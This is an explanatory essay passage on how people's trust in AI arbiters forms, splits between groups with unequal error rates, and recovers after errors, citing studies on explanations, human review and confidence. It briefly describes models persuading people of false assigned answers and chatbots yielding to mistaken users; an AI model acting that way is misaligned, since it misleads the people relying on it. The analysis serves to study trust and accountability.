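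A wrong verdict about a community's history could have the same effect on its members, who might conclude that the system was built for other people. But they would first have to notice the error. Speakers can see at once that a transcript is wrong because they know what they said. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ancestor usually can't check the answer, like the students who never learned which answers were right.

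### Two groups and one average

Suppose an AI arbiter is right in 98% of the disputes that make up 90% of its work, and in 78% of the other 10%, which concern a smaller group with little training data. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 78\% = 96\%$$

In every 1,000 disputes, the system makes 18 errors about the larger group and 22 about the smaller one. The smaller group accounts for a tenth of the disputes but more than half of the errors.

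Now suppose one person from each group asks for ten verdicts about their own group. If errors occur independently, the chances of at least one are

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 92\%$$

Most people in the larger group would receive only correct verdicts. Nearly everyone in the smaller group would receive at least one wrong verdict, and the average would be about two. If both groups could recognise errors, they would form very different opinions of the same system, and each group's opinion would fit the evidence it had.

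The two groups might also have trouble believing each other. Someone in the larger group who has received ten good answers could conclude that a person complaining about the system is exaggerating or just didn't like the verdict. The company can also quote the 96% figure. A gap in trust like the one between Black and white Americans over police face recognition could then grow without either group being unreasonable.

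Some of this split would be warranted. People in the smaller group should trust the system less about their own history than people in the larger group trust it about theirs. But if they extend that distrust to other subjects, they will also doubt verdicts on subjects where the system is right 98% of the time. People in the larger group will make the opposite mistake and trust its verdicts about the smaller group too much. When a person from each group disagrees about the smaller group's history, the one with less reason to doubt the system also knows less about the subject.

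The split in trust between the two groups depends on people noticing the errors. Suppose the larger group notices half of the errors it receives, because its subjects are easy to look up, while the smaller group notices only one in 25. The chance of noticing at least one error in ten verdicts is about 10% for the larger group and 8% for the smaller one. The two groups would trust the system about equally, even though it is wrong 11 times as often on the smaller group's subjects.

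Errors that people don't notice don't reduce trust in the system, but they still do harm. Someone may lose an argument they should have won, or repeat a false account of their own family. The company would also have little reason to fix the problem, since nobody would complain. Equal trust between groups is therefore poor evidence that a system treats them equally well.

If a journalist or an auditor then exposes years of such errors, the smaller group may lose its trust all at once. The experiments on error generalization suggest that its members would also trust rival systems less, including any that had done better.

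### Admitting, explaining and correcting errors

An AI system that admits an error during a conversation can stop people from accepting a wrong answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model sometimes gave up the answer it was supposed to defend, almost always because that answer was false. It then persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% when it kept defending the answer. The experiments did not test whether admitting an error changed how much people trusted the model's next answer.

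The AI systems admitted errors in only 4% of their conversations, though, and GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. The researchers had told the models to argue for their assigned answers, so an ordinary chatbot might admit errors more often. But it might also give in to users who are wrong, and an arbiter that backed down whenever someone objected couldn't settle disputes.

Explaining an AI system's errors can prevent a loss of trust, but it may also lead people to trust the system too much. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people became more distrustful of an automated system after seeing it err, unless they were told why it might make errors. The explanation also led people to rely on the system when they shouldn't have. The paper describes another study in which giving people a good reason for a poor recommendation made them more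 likely to accept it. If a company explains that its chatbot has little training data in Amharic, users may feel reassured that the company understands the problem, when they should trust the chatbot less in Amharic.

Explanations can also keep people from generalizing one system's error to another. People stopped blaming a second algorithm for the first one's failure when they read that the two had little in common. Telling people this would be honest for benefit systems from different contractors, but partly misleading for two chatbots that learned from much the same web pages.

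Correcting the fault may help more, especially if people can see that the system has changed. If Dai and colleagues are right that people generalize because they think AI can't learn, then seeing a system learn should make them generalize less. The earlier finding about algorithms that improve supports this. A company could re-examine the disputes its system got wrong, publish the new verdicts and notify the people who received the old ones. But it would first have to find the errors, and the people affected may be the only ones who can recognize them.

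Human review also seems to reassure people. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, participants read that an algorithm in Michigan had gotten most of its disability benefit calculations wrong. They rated the likelihood of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm made the decisions there, but at 4.30 if it assisted a person who made the final decision. After a story about a person's failure, the rating for a person working alone was 4.60. Participants had no evidence that the person in Ohio would catch any errors. Adding a reviewer who approves whatever the system produces could therefore restore trust without making the verdicts more accurate.

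Trust recovers less with time than one might expect. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI system had answered a question correctly. The system stated its confidence each time, and players learned the result after every bet. One group saw 60 questions on which the system's confidence was a good guide. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers after the first ten questions, followed by 45 questions on which the system was as reliable as before.

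The second group bet less from then on. In the last 20 rounds, its average bet was 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the group that never saw the bad answers. By then, its members' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had recovered, with 90% of their judgements correct compared with 92% in the other group. From the 19th question on, they earned 158 cents on average, while the other group earned 207.

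A single confidently wrong answer had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced trust less than confident errors did. An AI arbiter that indicates when its answers are uncertain may therefore protect both its users and its reputation, although it would need good calibration to do this on its weakest subjects.

Unlike most people who use chatbots, the players in this game learned the truth after every question. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) likewise found that trust grew as people saw accurate results, and dropped on the next task when relying on the AI had backfired. Without such results, people can't tell whether an arbiter has improved, whether or not they still trust it.
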